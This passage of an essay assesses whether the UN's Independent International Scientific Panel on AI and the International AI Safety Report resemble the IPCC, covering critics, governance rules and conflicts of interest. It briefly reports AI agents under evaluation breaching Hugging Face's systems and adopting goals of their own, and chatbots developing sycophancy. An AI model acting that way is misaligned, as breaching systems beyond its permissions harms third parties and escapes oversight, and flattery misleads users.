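James Broughel, a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, objected to the IPCC model itself. After Schmidt promoted the idea at a forum there, Broughel wrote in CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that an IPCC for AI would be "a historic mistake". He wrote that critics have widely faulted the IPCC for emphasising risks while playing down uncertainties and positive trends. He added that international bodies pressure scientists to conform to "artificial consensuses", which marginalises sceptics. He did not want to repeat this with AI, given how much society gains from innovation.

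Other critics of the IPCC think it errs in the opposite direction. The workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* said that governments with an interest in low estimates have pressured it, and that it has understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. That range is a demanding benchmark, so this evidence is not decisive either, but Broughel's statement mentions only that criticism exists and names no particular error. Neither complaint is a sound basis for predicting which way an AI panel would lean, because different interests would be pressuring it.

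Bommasani describes a safeguard against artificial consensus. When IPCC authors cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical scales of likelihood, so that the report conveys their uncertainty. This works only if the sceptics are among the authors, so Broughel's point about conformity is a reason to select a mixed group rather than to have no panel. His argument from innovation also assumes that the panel's findings would lead to harmful restrictions, when a panel could equally find that a feared risk is small.

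Broughel's colleague Jessica Melugin objected in the same statement that global regulation rarely achieves its goals, and gave the IPCC as an example of failure, but the IPCC assesses research and does not regulate. *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, an opinion article published by CEI and also carried by Fox News, makes the better objection that the IPCC politicises its findings by letting representatives of member countries shape the final reports. This applies to any panel that copies the IPCC's line-by-line approval, but not to IPAIS, which was to keep diplomats out.

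### Researchers in charge

Of the year's proposals, three are detailed enough for the six tests.

| Test | Marcus and Reuel's agency | Commission on Frontier AI | IPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments convene it | Doubtful: a non-profit with government support | Passes | Undecided |
| It assesses existing evidence | Fails: it develops tools and solutions | Passes, unless it merges with a research project | Passes in part: it also develops benchmarks |
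| It is policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive | Fails | Passes: the authors suggest adopting the IPCC's rule | Passes |
| It picks members for expertise | Passes in part: experts work alongside companies, governments and the public | Passes | Passes |
| Governments approve the text | No procedure | Optional | Fails, by design |
| Its reports recur | Undecided | Probable, but without a fixed cycle | Passes |

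The Commission resembles the IPCC more closely than IPAIS does, although the IPAIS proposal emphasizes the comparison much more. Like the IPCC, IPAIS would not do research or make policy, but it would leave out governments. Working without government approval would make it faster but give it less political weight, the same trade-off the International AI Safety Report later made.

The Carnegie Endowment concluded in August 2024 that no single effort could be fast, scientifically rigorous and broadly representative at once. It recommended several complementary efforts and suggested that the UN produce periodic scientific reports with deep involvement from member states, since it was best suited to that role.

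## From the International AI Safety Report to the UN Panel

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made his own proposal on 26 October 2023, the week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a speech that day, he said the IPCC had inspired it. *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*, his article for the Irish Times, proposed that the summit's participants nominate experts from around the world to a panel, which would report on the state of AI science. The IPAIS plan was more detailed, but Sunak led a government that could commission the work.

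At the summit, the nominated experts became advisers. On 2 November, the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to support a report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain provided the secretariat and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the frontier AI report, with leading academics to support him. The report was to summarise existing research and make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

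### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Each participating country nominates one adviser. The advisers meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government therefore cannot hold up a sentence the way it can during the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

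Three editions have come out so far.

| Edition | Published | Experts involved | Who nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Second edition | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

The expert counts include advisers as well as writers. A team of just over 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

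As early as May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute, which ran the secretariat, described the report as "inspired by" the IPCC. *Publication of the International Scientific Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated a description of it as "the closest thing we've got to an IPCC report for AI". The comparison is fair in that governments, including rivals such as China and the United States, asked for a neutral synthesis and let scientists write it.

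The report has also passed the recurrence test since its second edition, although no treaty or UN resolution guarantees a third. It still fails the approval test. It only narrowly passes the test of government convening, because a single government commissions it and owns the copyright, and that government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute.

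### The route through the UN

UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in the same month as Sunak's speech. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), argued that most of the world had no part in discussions of AI governance. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI's ministerial declaration and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

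Their first recommendation was an independent scientific panel, and they cited the IPCC and the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation as precedents. Volunteer experts would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could support the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Governments would discuss the findings in a separate policy dialogue, much as they use the IPCC's work at the UN climate conferences.

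The General Assembly adopted the idea on 22 September 2024, the same month it was recommended. In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the wider Pact for the Future, it decided to establish both a panel and a dialogue. Member states still had to agree on how the panel would work. Costa Rica and Spain led those talks in 2025, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process".

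Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. He says richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies, and governments also wanted to keep UN agencies, which compete for mandates and money, out of its decisions.

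In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed giving governments more power over the text. An advisory council would approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, and could amend the language by the same margin. The 2019 proposal by Swiss authors had also called for a qualified majority instead of the IPCC's consensus. Member states did not adopt the Oxford proposal.

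The developing countries appear to have gained something on nominations. The draft of 17 July, the fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), did not mention nominations by states or limit the number of members of one nationality. The final text does both. By then the negotiators had also agreed that the panel would not deal with military AI.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

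On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) without a vote. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. Candidates are chosen first for their expertise, but an interdisciplinary outlook and regional and gender balance also count. Government nominations receive "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

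Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

Each year the Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report based on existing research, and it may add thematic briefs. It presents the report at an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The co-chairs also hear the General Assembly's views up to twice a year. No clause requires governments to approve the text, and according to a press release from September 2026, the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

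Governments kept other forms of control over the Panel. The UN must support it from existing resources, so it also depends on voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during a review in the session that begins in September 2027.

### The appointment and the American objection

Guterres opened the call for candidates in October 2025 and announced a list of 40 proposed members the following February. According to the Inquirer, he said they came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but it voted on the members and appointed them over the objections of the United States. Their terms began on 12 February 2026.

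Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Like some critics of IPAIS, she mistook the Panel for a regulator. Governments cede no authority to a body that can only publish assessments. Authoritarian governments could still try to influence those assessments, but the limit of two members per country makes it hard for any one state to dominate. Her complaint about selection is stronger because, although the criteria were public, three UN bodies screened the candidates and the Secretary-General then presented a single list.

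The members first met on 3 March. They chose as co-chairs Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. To avoid overlap with the UN Panel, Bengio and colleagues had already narrowed the second edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

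### Six weeks to write a report

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. At a United Nations briefing that day, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. Bengio had described the method to the General Assembly on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Seven working groups drafted the material, and every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. The whole Panel met weekly, mostly online, and a smaller group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent editorial decisions.

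That is far faster than the IPCC works, partly because less time went to review. The UN Panel had not yet set up a regular way to consult outside experts, which Bengio mentioned only as a possible improvement. The first thematic brief was also quick. An advance unedited version appeared on 21 September, covering an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

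Ressa said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so members moved towards the centre to reach consensus. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Critics have long made the same complaint about the IPCC, so dropping government approval does not remove the bias towards moderate findings, which forty scientists can produce by themselves.

Both co-chairs refused to make recommendations. An AFP reporter told them that the IPCC had spent years explaining the science without success. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

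The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In June, Uruguay asked on behalf of the developing countries whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Ressa described one of its conclusions as a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, which is close to advice. In the press release for the September brief, Panel member Qinghua Lu called for new safeguards. The brief itself reviewed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which is within the Panel's mandate.

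### Independence from governments, companies and donors

Oweke wrote in June 2026, before the report came out, that nobody trusts a scientific panel's work if governments interfere too much, and that governments have no reason to use it if the scientists work in complete isolation. The IPCC manages this tension with a plenary of states that sets its rules. The UN Panel has to write its own rules because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. Oweke thought this gave members unusual freedom but was "a tall order" for 40 people who met mostly online and were mostly unfamiliar with the UN.

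Ressa answered Oweke by name before the General Assembly. She said that the members felt the pull of governments and of an industry that funds much of the research, and that they "have held the line". This is a statement of intent, and outsiders have had little to check it against.

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), set out what such a check would require. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the Panel. The Panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They asked for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must step aside. The IPCC keeps disclosures confidential,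 but a standing committee reviews them.

They also asked whether governments could filter the Panel's findings, as they can at the IPCC. According to the September press release, governments cannot. The release is less reassuring about the secretariat, which the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. Oweke recalled that member states had been unwilling to entrust this work to that office. According to the release, however, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

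The Panel also has members from industry. Oweke counted four whose main jobs were at large American technology companies, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named one of them as Joëlle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind. On 25 September, the Byline Times investigation *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

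Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding. Four days before the article appeared, the Panel published an unflattering assessment of an incident at OpenAI. It concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. But donors and employers can also influence which subjects a panel considers important. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear why the report put catastrophic risk and frontier AI ahead of the harms of existing systems, and wanted the Panel to explain how it ranks topics.

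Their complaint about consensus is harder to answer. They quoted the report's disclaimer that "no member endorses every point", which does not fit Ressa's description of the report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. Readers cannot tell which findings divided the members. Using the IPCC's calibrated terms for confidence would help, as would adopting the rule that lets advisers to the International AI Safety Report record their dissent.

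### A definition of AI without people

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's language. The Panel defined AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". This definition mentions neither humans nor objectives, unlike the OECD's 2019 definition, which referred to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argued that the Panel's wording presents products as independent actors and draws attention away from the companies that build them. The IPCC, by contrast, states plainly that human activity causes global warming.

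Salvaggio has a good case against particular sentences. The Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" leaves out the companies that trained and released them. The definition probably matters less. The OECD had dropped "human-defined" in 2023, so the Panel was following a change that governments had already made. The IPCC's statement about human activity is also a finding, not part of its definition of climate, and the Panel's report comparably attributes harm primarily to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledged.

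### The six tests applied to the UN Panel

| Test | What the UN Panel does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments convene it | The General Assembly created it and appoints its members | Passes |
| It assesses existing evidence | Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research | Passes |
| It is policy-relevant, not policy-prescriptive | The resolution rules out prescription, and the co-chairs decline to recommend policies | Passes, though some statements come close to advice |
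| It picks members for expertise | Experts serve in a personal capacity, with balance and state nominations also considered | Passes |
| Governments approve the text | Neither governments nor the UN review or approve it | Fails, by design |
| Its reports recur | It must report every year | Passes, subject to the review in 2027 |

The UN Panel is therefore an IPCC-style panel. It resembles the IPCC more closely than the International AI Safety Report does because it belongs to an organisation of nearly every state and has a mandate to report every year. As with that report, governments do not approve its findings, which allows faster publication but gives the findings less political weight. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, opposed the appointment of the Panel's members. The first full annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027,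 a few months before the Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms.
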